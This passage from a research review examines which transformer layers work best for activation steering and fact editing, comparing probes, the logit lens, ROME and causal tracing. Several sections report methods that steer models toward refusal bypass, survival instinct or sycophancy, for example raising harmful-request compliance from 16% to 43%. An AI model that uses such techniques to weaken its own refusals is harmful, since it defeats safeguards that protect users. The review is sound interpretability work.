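| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but cannot supply the knowledge that a role requires. This is plausible, since a constant vector seems poorly suited to supplying the facts of a person's life. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the type of behavior from the effect of the layer. They acknowledge this limitation and expect the best layer to vary by behavior. They steered at layer 15, which is within Raj's range for this model but just past the band that Liu and colleagues found, so it is unclear whether that layer was a good choice for public figures.

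The model scored well at playing Marie Curie when prompted, but this doesn't show that one constant vector could make it do so from layer 15, because a prompt gives every layer additional tokens to attend to.

Even at layer 15, the ranking of behavior types changed between experiments. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength from 1 to 20, persona archetypes and style cues had higher peak scores than personality traits. In the comparison with prompting, personality traits scored far higher than persona archetypes. As strength increased, scores generally rose at first and then declined, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting, so a high trait score often came with a poor answer.

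### Reasoning models at two or three layers

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested six behaviors, including refusal, sycophancy and survival instinct, in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For each model, they used the same layer for all six behaviors.

| Model | Layers tried | Layer used |
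| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15, 20, 25 of 32 | 15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20, 32 of 40 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20, 21 of 24 | 20 |
| QwQ-32B | 32, 50 of 64 | 32 |

In every model, Kortukov and colleagues used the earliest layer they had tried, so an even earlier one might have worked better. They also tested only coarse strengths, scaling each vector to the length of the mean activation and multiplying it by up to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. Their weakest vector was therefore half as long as the mean activation, compared with a fifth of the typical activation in Raj's test at seven depths.

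Steering ruined nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's outputs for refusal, wealth seeking and prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the material the model is given). In QwQ-32B, steering did not work for survival instinct.

Kortukov and colleagues could still change these behaviors without adding a vector. Their method samples ten candidates for the next sentence, uses a probe on the activations to estimate how likely each is to lead to the behavior, and keeps the one with the highest or lowest estimate, depending on whether the goal is more or less of the behavior. With gpt-oss-20b, this raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 16% to 43%, or lowered it to 3%. With QwQ-32B, it raised the share of answers showing survival instinct from 41% to 70%, or lowered it to 20%. The unsteered model wrote every candidate sentence, so the models could already produce both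 behaviors.

Kortukov and colleagues suspect that the problem was the vectors, which came from final answers, where the behavior has already appeared in the text. Probes trained on those answers predicted the outcome poorly from early reasoning, while probes trained on sentences from the whole response did much better. A vector from final answers may therefore represent a behavior the model has already shown rather than the decision it is about to make. Steering at the same layers with the direction from the better probes would have tested this, but they used those probes only to choose sentences.

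### Choosing layers by the separation of two classes

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) choose which layers to steer before any steering. They average the activations for harmful and harmless prompts at each layer and project both averages onto a single direction used for the whole model. They steer only the layers where the two projections have opposite signs. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two classes overlap in the early layers, lie on opposite sides in the middle layers, and are less strongly separated near the end. At the selected layers, Dang and Ngo rotate the activation within a plane containing the chosen direction instead of adding a vector, so the activation's length doesn't change.

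The rule was tested by rotating different sets of layers and counting how many of 104 harmful requests led to a harmful answer, as judged by the HarmBench classifier.

| Layers rotated | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Second half | 4% | 0% | 24% |
| A random half | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| All | 31% | 55% | 28% |
| Those with opposite signs | 74% | 85% | 68% |

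The selected layers clearly work, but the comparison favors them because Dang and Ngo tuned the angle only for those layers, then used it for every other set. The zeros for the first half of the layers are therefore weak evidence that early layers cannot change refusal.

The rule also depends on where zero lies. It would skip a layer with projections of 1 and 5, which are far apart but have the same sign, and select one with projections of −0.1 and 0.1, which are close together but have opposite signs. Even a layer with clear separation may not be the best place to steer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that, in one model, the best layer for reading a concept is seven layers above the best layer for steering it.

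A second test by Dang and Ngo shows how much a layer's success depends on the operation applied there. With the same layers and the same angle, an older rotation formula produced harmful answers to only 3%, 0% and 2% of requests in the three models. They attribute this to the older formula changing the activation's length, but the formula as they write it preserves the length. For example, with an angle of zero and a plane spanned by the first two coordinates, it turns (3, 4, 5) into (5, 0, 5), and both have a squared length of 50.

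The older formula rotates the in-plane part of every activation to the same fixed angle, while the newer one rotates each activation by the same amount, so the best angle for one may not suit the other. The older formula reached 51% in Qwen2.5-3B when applied to all layers at its best angle.

### Why steering fails at a layer

Steering at a layer can fail for at least three reasons, each of which needs its own control experiment: the behavior may be unreachable from that layer, the vector may be poor, or the steering strength may be wrong.

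Steering strength is the easiest to check. The experimenter should try many strengths at each layer, expressed as a share of the activation's length, and measure both the behavior and the damage to the text at each one. With steps as large as those of Kortukov and colleagues, the first nonzero strength can already break the text. If random vectors of the same length damage the text as badly as the steering vector does, the size of the push is probably the cause. If they leave the text intact, the cause is the steering vector's direction.

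To test the vector, the experimenter should change only the vector and keep the layer and strength fixed. Liu and colleagues did this by comparing vectors made from rationales with vectors made from final answers. The two kinds were only weakly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.37, where 1 means the same direction. In a scenario about giving in to social pressure, the rationale vector made the model agree to help, while the answer vector made it decline. Someone who had tried only the answer vector might have wrongly concluded that steering at that layer couldn't make the model agree. The number of examples used to make a vector also matters. Bas and Novak found that, for a vegan persona, vectors made from more examples kept working at higher strengths.

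Layer sweeps usually confound the vector with the layer, because most experimenters compute a new vector at each layer where they steer. Moving from layer 13 to layer 8 then changes both. A better design would also add the layer-13 vector at layer 8. If that vector works there and layer 8's own vector doesn't, the behavior was reachable from layer 8 and the problem was how layer 8's vector was extracted. If the layer-13 vector fails, the result is harder to interpret, since the two layers may represent the same behavior in different directions.

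Testing whether a behavior is out of reach from a layer where steering failed requires using an optimizer to search for a vector that produces it. The search has to use the same positions and size limit as the original experiment, and one vector for all prompts. Finding a vector that works shows that the behavior is reachable, but finding none is only weak evidence that it isn't, because searches often miss vectors that would work. Repeating the search with a strength that depends on the activation, as Cai and colleagues did near the output, would also help. If that works where every constant vector fails, the limit comes from using a constant vector and not from the layer.

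Some behaviors are hard to steer from any layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) swept every layer of Qwen3.5-9B and found that survival instinct barely rose above its unsteered level at any of them. Bas and Novak cite earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who swept all layers and strengths and still found many behaviors they could not steer and some that moved in the opposite direction. These failures could come from poor vectors, but not from a bad choice of layer. Searching for other vectors at those layers could show whether any work, but none of the five main studies of steering across behaviors or layers did this.

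## Whether reading a concept at a layer predicts control there

Testing steering at every layer takes a lot of computing time, so researchers often train a linear probe at each layer instead and steer where the probe reads the concept best. Some also use the probe's weights as the steering vector, which *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls "probe-then-steer". Both practices assume that steering can change a concept at a layer where a probe can read it.

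Control theory defines these two properties separately. A system is observable if no two starting states produce the same sequence of measurements. *When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025) gives the rank test for linear systems, also due to Kalman. If the sensor measures Cx, the rows of C, CA, CA², ..., CAⁿ⁻¹ must span all n dimensions of the state.

Neither readability nor controllability implies the other. In the two-number system where b never changes and the input adds to a, a sensor on b reads it perfectly, but no input can change it. If a feeds into b instead, the input can set both numbers, but a sensor on a alone never reveals b, because a does not depend on b.

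In a language model, an unrestricted steering vector can set a probe's reading at the same layer to any value, but the text may not change. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) distinguishes controllability of the state from "output controllability", the ability to reach any desired output. Suppose an early layer writes the truth of a statement into one coordinate and a copy of it into another, and later layers use only the original. A probe can read the truth perfectly from the copy, but adding to the copy doesn't change the text. Conversely, in the x-and-m example, a probe can learn nothing from m because m is 1 on every prompt, but adding −2 to m reverses every answer.

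### Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) looks for a kind of reading that does predict control. The method, the Linear Accessibility Profile, takes three measurements at each layer.

The main measurement is logit-lens accuracy, the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct next token first, which requires no training. The second measurement first uses a small nonlinear network to add a learned correction to the activation. Billa calls the difference between the two accuracies the probe gap. For the third, Billa adds random vectors 1% as long as the activation and records how far the logits move. Layers that amplified the random vectors most were generally the worst for steering, so high gain does not help if it is not in a useful direction.

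In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens got no arithmetic problem right at layer 18, while the nonlinear probe got 88% right. At layer 23 the figures were 69% and 89%. Billa sorts such results into three regimes:

| Nonlinear probe | Logit lens | Interpretation | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | The concept is absent | No steering method works |
| High | Low | Present, but not aligned with the output | Difference of means fails, nonlinear methods may work |
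| High | High | Aligned with the output | Difference of means works |

To test the predictions, Billa picked one answer per task, such as "9" for arithmetic. The steering vector was the difference in mean activations between prompts with that answer and the other prompts. Billa added it to the activations on the other prompts at each layer and measured how much the probability of that answer rose.

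Layers with high logit-lens accuracy were usually the best ones for steering. An ordinary trained probe was a poor guide because it classified the prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including layers where steering did nothing. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", steering at the trained probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the logit lens's best layer. A vector from "London" to "Paris" had no effect at Gemma's middle layer, but at layer 22 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

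The proposed explanation is that the readout is roughly linear, so adding a vector d to the activation adds the unembedding of d to the logits. Steering works if this raises the target token's logit. The linear approximation is good near the end of the network, but a vector added early passes through many layers that can change it.

### What the correlations cover

Billa also asked which concepts can be steered at all. Across the original tasks, which differed in format and in the number of possible answers, the highest logit-lens accuracy did not significantly predict the steering effect (rank correlation 0.18). Billa then built 25 concept families that were more uniform, each with two one-token answers, such as Europe or Asia and hot or cold. Steering results were available for 24 of them on Gemma-2-2B and 23 on each of four other models. The correlations for these families were much higher,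 between 0.86 and 0.91.

Part of this correlation is a floor effect, as Billa acknowledges. Many families had almost no logit-lens accuracy and almost no steering effect, and this cluster of points near zero raises the correlation. Among families with accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on the other three models. These figures come from only 9 to 14 families per model.

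The steering vectors also differed greatly in length. In a table of ten concepts, the vector for Europe or Asia has length 112.5 and the one for natural or artificial has length 2.4. The two concepts with the smallest steering effects have the two shortest vectors. Billa seems to have added each vector at its natural length, so some concepts may have appeared "unsteerable" only because their vectors were short. Rescaling every vector to the same fraction of the activation's length would show how much of the correlation remains.

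The logit lens might also just be measuring whether the model answers a prompt correctly. Its accuracy was 47% to 95% on prompts that the model answered correctly and at most 17% on the rest. The model's own accuracy on unsteered prompts might therefore predict steering nearly as well.

There are exceptions even within the 24 families. The "even or odd" family had a logit-lens accuracy of 0.27 but hardly responded to steering, because its vector did not point toward the token "odd". Billa lists "he or she" as a second exception, with an effect of 0.012, but its effect in the full table is 0.151, one of the largest.

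All of these answers are single tokens. For longer answers, Billa suggests applying the logit lens at every generation step or only to the first token, but has not systematically tested either. In one demonstration with refusal, which has no single correct token, Billa instead measured how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. This separation correlated at 0.945 with the steering effect across the eight layers tested. It measures readability much as a probe's accuracy does, so probes can sometimes be a good guide to which layer to steer.

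### Does a failed probe rule out steering?

Steering can work even when a nonlinear probe fails, because a probe tests what is already in the activation, and a steering vector can add what is missing. Subramani and colleagues made GPT-2 write chosen sentences by changing only the start token's activation, which contained nothing about those sentences beforehand, so any probe for them would have failed there. Billa's conclusion that "no steering method can work, regardless of technique" when the nonlinear probe fails therefore does not follow.

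A narrower claim is more plausible. If two groups of prompts have the same distribution of activations at a layer, the difference between their averages is only noise, and adding it should not produce the concept. But a failed probe doesn't show that the distributions are the same. Billa's nonlinear probe has about 2.4 million parameters and was trained on a few hundred prompts per task, so it may have missed information that was present.

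Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for cases where steering fails although the logit lens can read the answer, but more often found cases where steering works although the lens cannot read it. The experiments covered 12 word tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each steering vector was the difference between the mean activations on prompts with and without worked examples. With 10% accuracy as the threshold for success, 3 of the 72 task-model pairs were readable but not steerable, and 10 were steerable but not readable.

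In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time. Without steering, the logit lens placed the right token in its top ten at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. A nonlinear probe could read the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, including this one. In the other 5, the probe either stayed below the threshold or did not clearly beat a control probe trained on shuffled answers.

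The two success rates are not directly comparable, however. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the logit lens was scored only on the next token. Even after steering, the right capital was in the logit lens's top ten at most 7.8% of the time. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own prediction. If the 7.8% covers that layer, the capital must usually have come a token or more later, or the test used the wrong form of the token. Some of the ten cases may therefore be artifacts of scoring.

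Tasks where both methods succeeded avoid this problem, but they still conflict with Billa's rule for choosing layers. For the past tense in the instruction-tuned Llama, steering worked best at about layer 14 on average, but logit-lens accuracy first passed 10% at layer 24. Steering at the layer where that accuracy was highest would have been at least ten layers too late.

The difference probably arises because Billa's vectors represent an answer and Nadaf's represent a task. An answer vector can work by raising one token's logit on every prompt. The same task vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, which no constant added after the last layer can do, so later layers have to combine the vector with the country in the prompt. Consistent with this, applying the unembedding to the task vectors gave mostly unrelated word fragments, even for vectors that steered with over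 90% accuracy.

### Emotion in three multimodal models

Even when both reading and steering work, they may work best at different layers. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* compares the best layers for each in models that take text, audio and images. It trains probes for five emotions, then steers the models' writing by adding emotion vectors 0.12 times as long as the activation. A separate classifier scores the emotion in the resulting text. The table gives the best layers as a share of depth, from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.

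| Model | Best for probing | Best for steering | Correlation across layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The researchers describe a 26-fold gap between steering in the middle-to-late layers and steering at the layer that was best for probing. The figure comes from the first and last rows of this comparison, which used a joy vector in Qwen2.5-Omni:

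| Layers steered | Change in joy score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 |
| 18 only | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 |
| 27 only | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 |

The 26-fold gap is between steering at four layers and steering at one. Moving a single intervention from layer 27 to layer 18 added 0.131 to the score, and steering at three more layers added another 0.397. The researchers argue that position matters more than the number of layers, because the move to layer 18 increased the score seven-fold. But that ratio divides by a score close to zero, and the interval for layer 18 includes zero. A fairer test would have compared the four layers with four late ones.

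The single-layer sweep is better evidence. It covered all 28 layers, with 20 prompts and five random seeds for each setting. The effect peaked at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040), while the first six layers and the last three had almost no effect. This supports the claim that the last layer was a poor place to steer, though how much worse it was is uncertain.

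It is less clear that the last layer was the best one for reading emotion in text, because the probing score for Qwen2.5-Omni measures how well probes trained on audio or images work on text. A layer could represent emotion in text clearly and still score badly if it represents emotion in speech differently.

The researchers also call the steering band, from 0.48 to 0.74 of depth, an "architectural invariant", but three layers picked at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six. MiniCPM adds little support. Steering it at four layers had no clear effect on joy (+0.022, with an interval that includes zero), so its best layer may just reflect noise. Probing accuracy also had some predictive value. Its correlation with the steering effect was at least 0.30 in all three models, so none met the researchers' preregistered criterion of a correlation below 0.30. They relied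 on a second criterion, a distance of at least five layers between the two peaks, which all three models met.

To explain the gap, they applied the logit lens to Qwen2.5-Omni. The word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 tokens at layer 23, after the steering peak at about layer 19. They suggest that steering works once the emotion is represented but before the model settles on a token. They turned this into a formula that multiplies probing accuracy above some threshold by the number of layers remaining. The formula matched the best steering layer in Qwen2.5-Omni and missed by one layer in Phi-4, but they had fitted two parameters separately to each model, and it still missed by nine layers in MiniCPM.

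### Different directions at the same layer

A change of layer usually brings a new vector too. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, keep the layer fixed and vary only the direction:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, rescaled to length 1

Here Δμ is the difference of means, and Σ describes how activations vary within each class. When λ is very large, w is the difference of means. When λ is small, w avoids directions in which examples of the same class vary widely, which generally makes it a better probe.

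Suppose one coordinate is a = c + n and another is b = n, where c is the concept (+1 or −1) and n is noise with an average of zero. The best probe is a − b, which recovers c exactly. The difference of means points along a alone, because the average of b is the same in both classes. A step of length 1 along the probe's direction changes a by only about 0.71, compared with 1 for the same step along the difference of means. The probe step also changes b, which has no effect if later layers use only a.

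Sadeghi and Becker tested whether reading a concept predicts control over it, using truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions at an equal side effect, measured as the change in next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. The best probes ranked a positive example above a negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. A direction between them did better there, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the same texts were used for probing and steering.

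In a sweep over ten depths, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Failing to steer with a probe's weights is therefore weak evidence that the concept can't be controlled at that layer. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes trained without a penalty on large weights can rely heavily on directions that have almost no effect on the network's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), changing sparse autoencoder features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behavior, while changing features important to both changed both.

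In *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), probes on six Pythia models could read the target variable almost perfectly after just 1,000 training steps. But in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, adding the probe's direction had no more effect than adding a random vector. Xun points out that this shows only that a good direction for reading may be a bad one for steering, not that steering is impossible. The study did not test a difference-of-means vector at the same layers, so we can't tell whether the layer or the direction was at fault.

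Trying more directions does not always help. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that a model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only modestly above the 66.7% from always guessing the more common class. None of the 29 steering setups, which included difference-of-means vectors, corrected the errors. This goal was unusually demanding because each question needs its own correction, so a fixed vector could help only by improving the reasoning in general.

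### One token or a whole text

Sadeghi and Becker's sweep also shows that the best layer depends on what the experimenter measures. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering favored a true answer over the best false one, using the probabilities of the whole answers. For sentiment, they measured the odds of positive words over negative ones. These are their results for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. A probe score is the chance that the probe ranks a positive example above a negative one. Steering effects for the two concepts are on different scales.

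| Layer | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

From layer 10 upward, the probe scores barely changed, while the effect of steering for truthfulness almost disappeared and the effect of steering for sentiment more than tripled. The other two models also lost most of the truthfulness effect in their upper layers. The sentiment effect kept rising in Qwen, but in Gemma it peaked halfway through the layers and then fell by about 40%.

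The limit on side effects was different at each layer, which complicates the comparison. For truthfulness in LLaMA, the limit was about 15 times as high at layer 28 as at layer 4, so a tighter limit cannot explain the weak effect at layer 28. For sentiment, a looser limit in late layers could explain some of the rise.

Late layers suit Billa's one-token answers because making the model say "Paris" on every prompt requires raising the same logit each time. A constant vector near the output can do this, since few layers remain to distort it and the answer ends before the model has to produce a different word. Favoring positive words over negative ones is a similar task.

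A joyful paragraph needs different words at different positions. A constant vector added near the output favors much the same words at every step, which is also why it could not make GPT-2 write a chosen sentence. Later layers can combine a vector added in the middle of the network with the context, provided the model has already computed the features the vector is meant to change. True answers to varied questions also need different words each time, which fits the mid-depth peak for truthfulness.

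The emotion experiments are consistent with this account. Steering toward joy had almost no effect in the last three layers of Qwen2.5-Omni when the classifier scored texts of up to 80 tokens, while steering toward positive words worked well at layer 28 of 32 in LLaMA. But the two experiments used different models, vectors and scoring methods. A direct test would add the same vector at each layer and measure both the next-token odds and the tone of the full text.

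The account also doesn't predict an exact layer. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), vectors that switch the language a model writes in worked across several model families, but the best layer varied with the model, its size, the pair of languages and the direction of the switch.

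## Editing facts at layers where they do not seem to be stored

To change a single fact in a model, such as where a building stands, researchers usually edit the model's weights instead of steering its activations. Many first try to find the layer that stores the fact and then edit that layer, much as others use probes to choose a layer for steering. But in the best-known test, edits worked about equally well at almost every layer, regardless of where the fact seemed to be stored.

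### How a weight edit differs from a steering vector

A steering vector has an effect only in runs where someone adds it, and it usually adds the same amount whatever the input. A weight edit acts at one layer in every run, but what it adds depends on the input. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which edits the second matrix of one multilayer perceptron. The perceptron's first matrix and its nonlinearity turn what the perceptron reads from the stream into a vector k, called the key. (It is unrelated to the keys in attention.) The second matrix, W, turns k into the vector that the perceptron adds to the stream. ROME replaces W with W + abᵀ, so the perceptron now adds

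Wk + (b · k) a

Here a works like a steering vector, and b · k sets its strength.

Suppose we want GPT-2 XL to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME averages k at the last token of "Space Needle" over 50 short random contexts, which gives k\*. An optimizer then searches for a vector v\* that makes the otherwise unchanged model answer "Paris" when the perceptron outputs v\* at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that it still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. The edit is then

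a = v\* − Wk\*, b = C⁻¹k\* / (k\* · C⁻¹k\*)

where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. This choice makes the perceptron output exactly v\* for k\* while disturbing other keys as little as possible. If C is the identity matrix and k\* has length 1, b equals k\*. The Space Needle then gets the whole change, a subject whose key has a dot product of 0.1 with k\* gets a tenth of it, and a subject whose key is at a right angle gets none.

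Finding v\* shows that "Paris" is reachable from that layer and position on that prompt. The formula for a and b then turns the vector into a rule that applies mainly to one subject.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of patching that takes three runs, to choose where to edit. In the first run, the model is given "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The second run adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually destroys the answer. The third run keeps the noise but restores one activation from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" is 0.9 in the first run, 0.1 in the second and 0.5 in the third, restoring that activation has recovered half of the probability lost to the noise.

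The noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring perceptron outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that perceptrons in the middle layers recall facts when the model processes the subject's last token.

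As a check, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME at many combinations of layer and token position. ROME worked best at the subject's last token, and the edits generalized best at layer 18, close to the tracing peak. But the comparison used averages over many facts, and these can peak at similar layers even if tracing an individual fact gives no information about where to edit it.

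### Tracing and editing 652 facts in GPT-J

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts at layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit.

The experiment used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact, editing one layer at a time (layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28). The rewrite score is the increase in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.90 scores about 0.90. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Facts with stronger tracing effects at layer 6 were slightly harder to rewrite there (correlation −0.13), and the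 correlation was close to zero at most other layers.

Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in success they could predict from the edit layer, from the tracing effect at that layer, and from both. They did the same for two other scores. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to other wordings of the prompt. The neighborhood score is high if the edit doesn't change the answers for similar subjects.

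| Score | Edit layer | Tracing effect | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Paraphrase | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Neighborhood | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Average of the three | 62.0% | 0.3% | 62.9% |

The 94.7% is less informative than it looks, because eight of the nine layers scored near the maximum. Almost all of the variance must therefore come from layer 28, where the reported prediction errors imply an average score close to zero. This failure is expected because ROME writes its change at the subject's last token, and after the last perceptron there is no attention to carry that change to later tokens. Success at the other layers varied so little that there was little left for tracing to predict.

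The paraphrase score is a better test because the layer leaves most of its variance unexplained. Tracing explained only another 2.4 points, though some of the remaining variance may be noise.

Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added just 0.2 points to the prediction of rewrite scores. This addresses the possible objection that facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of the fact. The same conclusion held in their tests with GPT-2 XL, with a second set of facts, and with a localization method that sets activations to zero.

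### One answer or a rule

The rewrite score measures one answer to one prompt. The other two scores are closer to asking whether the edit reaches a rule: if the Autonomous University of Madrid is now in Sweden, the model should put it there in any wording and leave other Spanish universities in Spain. (None of the scores covers questions that need the fact partway through a longer computation.)

Edits to different layers can be equally good at changing one answer but differ in how well they generalize. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing the last three layers of Gemma3, a model that takes images and text, with editing layers chosen by causal tracing. The edit succeeded on its own prompt about equally often (94.8% and 95.2%), but on a finer-grained test of generalization the traced layers scored 75.0% and the last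 three 70.9%. The traced layers did slightly worse at leaving closely related knowledge unchanged, scoring 17.4% against 19.8%.

Hase and colleagues also measured how much an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject. Edits at later layers usually disturbed it less, contrary to the trend in the other scores. Including this measure made the overall differences between layers smaller and moved the best layers slightly toward the middle.

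### Four altered editing problems

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts edit success better when the edit more closely resembles tracing. They used four variants of the original editing problem, Error Injection, and made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning that limited how far each weight could move. The last two columns show how much additional variance in the rewrite score, in percentage points, tracing explained beyond what the edit layer alone explained.

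| Problem | Aim of the edit | ROME | Fine-tuning five layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error Injection | Produce a false answer | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Produce the true answer despite noise on the subject | 0.3 | 3.2 |

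Fact Forcing with fine-tuning had the strongest link to tracing. Fact Amplification has the same target answer but no noise, so Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to the noised input. This makes sense because an edit for a noised subject has to supply information that the noise destroyed, as the restored activation does in tracing. With a clean subject, the edit can build on existing information or override it.

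Even for Fact Forcing, the link was weak. Always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing result for each fact.

### Why an edit can work where the fact is not stored

Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, and an edit before or after the layers that normally supply the fact may be able to override them. The new answer is in the reachable set of many layers, so a successful edit at one layer does not show that the original fact was stored there.

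For a ROME edit to work at a layer, the key there must distinguish the subject, and later layers must be able to turn the added vector into the new answer. Neither condition requires the layer to hold the old fact. Suppose the key k has two components, p and q, and the layer's weight matrix W passes only q on to the residual stream. The Eiffel Tower gives p = 1 and the Colosseum gives p = −1, while q is 0 for both, so the original layer adds nothing that distinguishes the two buildings. If an edit makes the layer output p + q, the layer adds 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, using information that was already in k but that W did not pass on.

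Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found evidence that ROME uses such ignored information. In GPT-2 models, k has four times as many dimensions as the stream, so W ignores at least three-quarters of them. For edits at layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely imitated ROME by changing k along a single direction, without changing the weights. When they removed the part of the direction that W ignores, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. The ignored part identified the subject, and the rest changed the output in a way the layer normally would not.

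Makelov and colleagues use the term "interpretability illusion" for the mistake of concluding from a successful change of this kind that the layer normally carries the fact. In a separate task about names, they could still find a direction that changed the model's behavior after replacing a perceptron's weights with random numbers. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition would count even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They also attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. This dispute is about what the original model does, and it does not settle whether an edit can create a new route to the answer, which is all that reachability requires.

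### Editing random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the same inference on a behavior instead of a fact. They asked whether editing a few attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) could make Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Their score was the product of ratings for truthfulness and informativeness, so the model could not score well by giving uninformative answers.

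They first followed an earlier method, which trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads, picks the 16 with the most accurate probes, and adds difference-of-means vectors there. These heads clearly beat 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). On its own, this result would be good reason to think that the chosen heads were special for truthfulness.

But the vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so heads with poor probes may have received poor vectors. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, adding a learned vector with a strength that depended on the activations. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both did nearly as well as training the attention output matrices across the whole model.

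Editing a single head matched the model-wide training for 5 of 24 randomly chosen heads, and none of the 5 had high probing accuracy. Location still mattered, since the other 19 did not match it, but the probes did not identify the heads that worked. The heads with accurate probes kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to assign probabilities to given answers.

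This experiment says nothing directly about layers, but it shows again how a poor vector can make a location look ineffective.

### Tests on newer models

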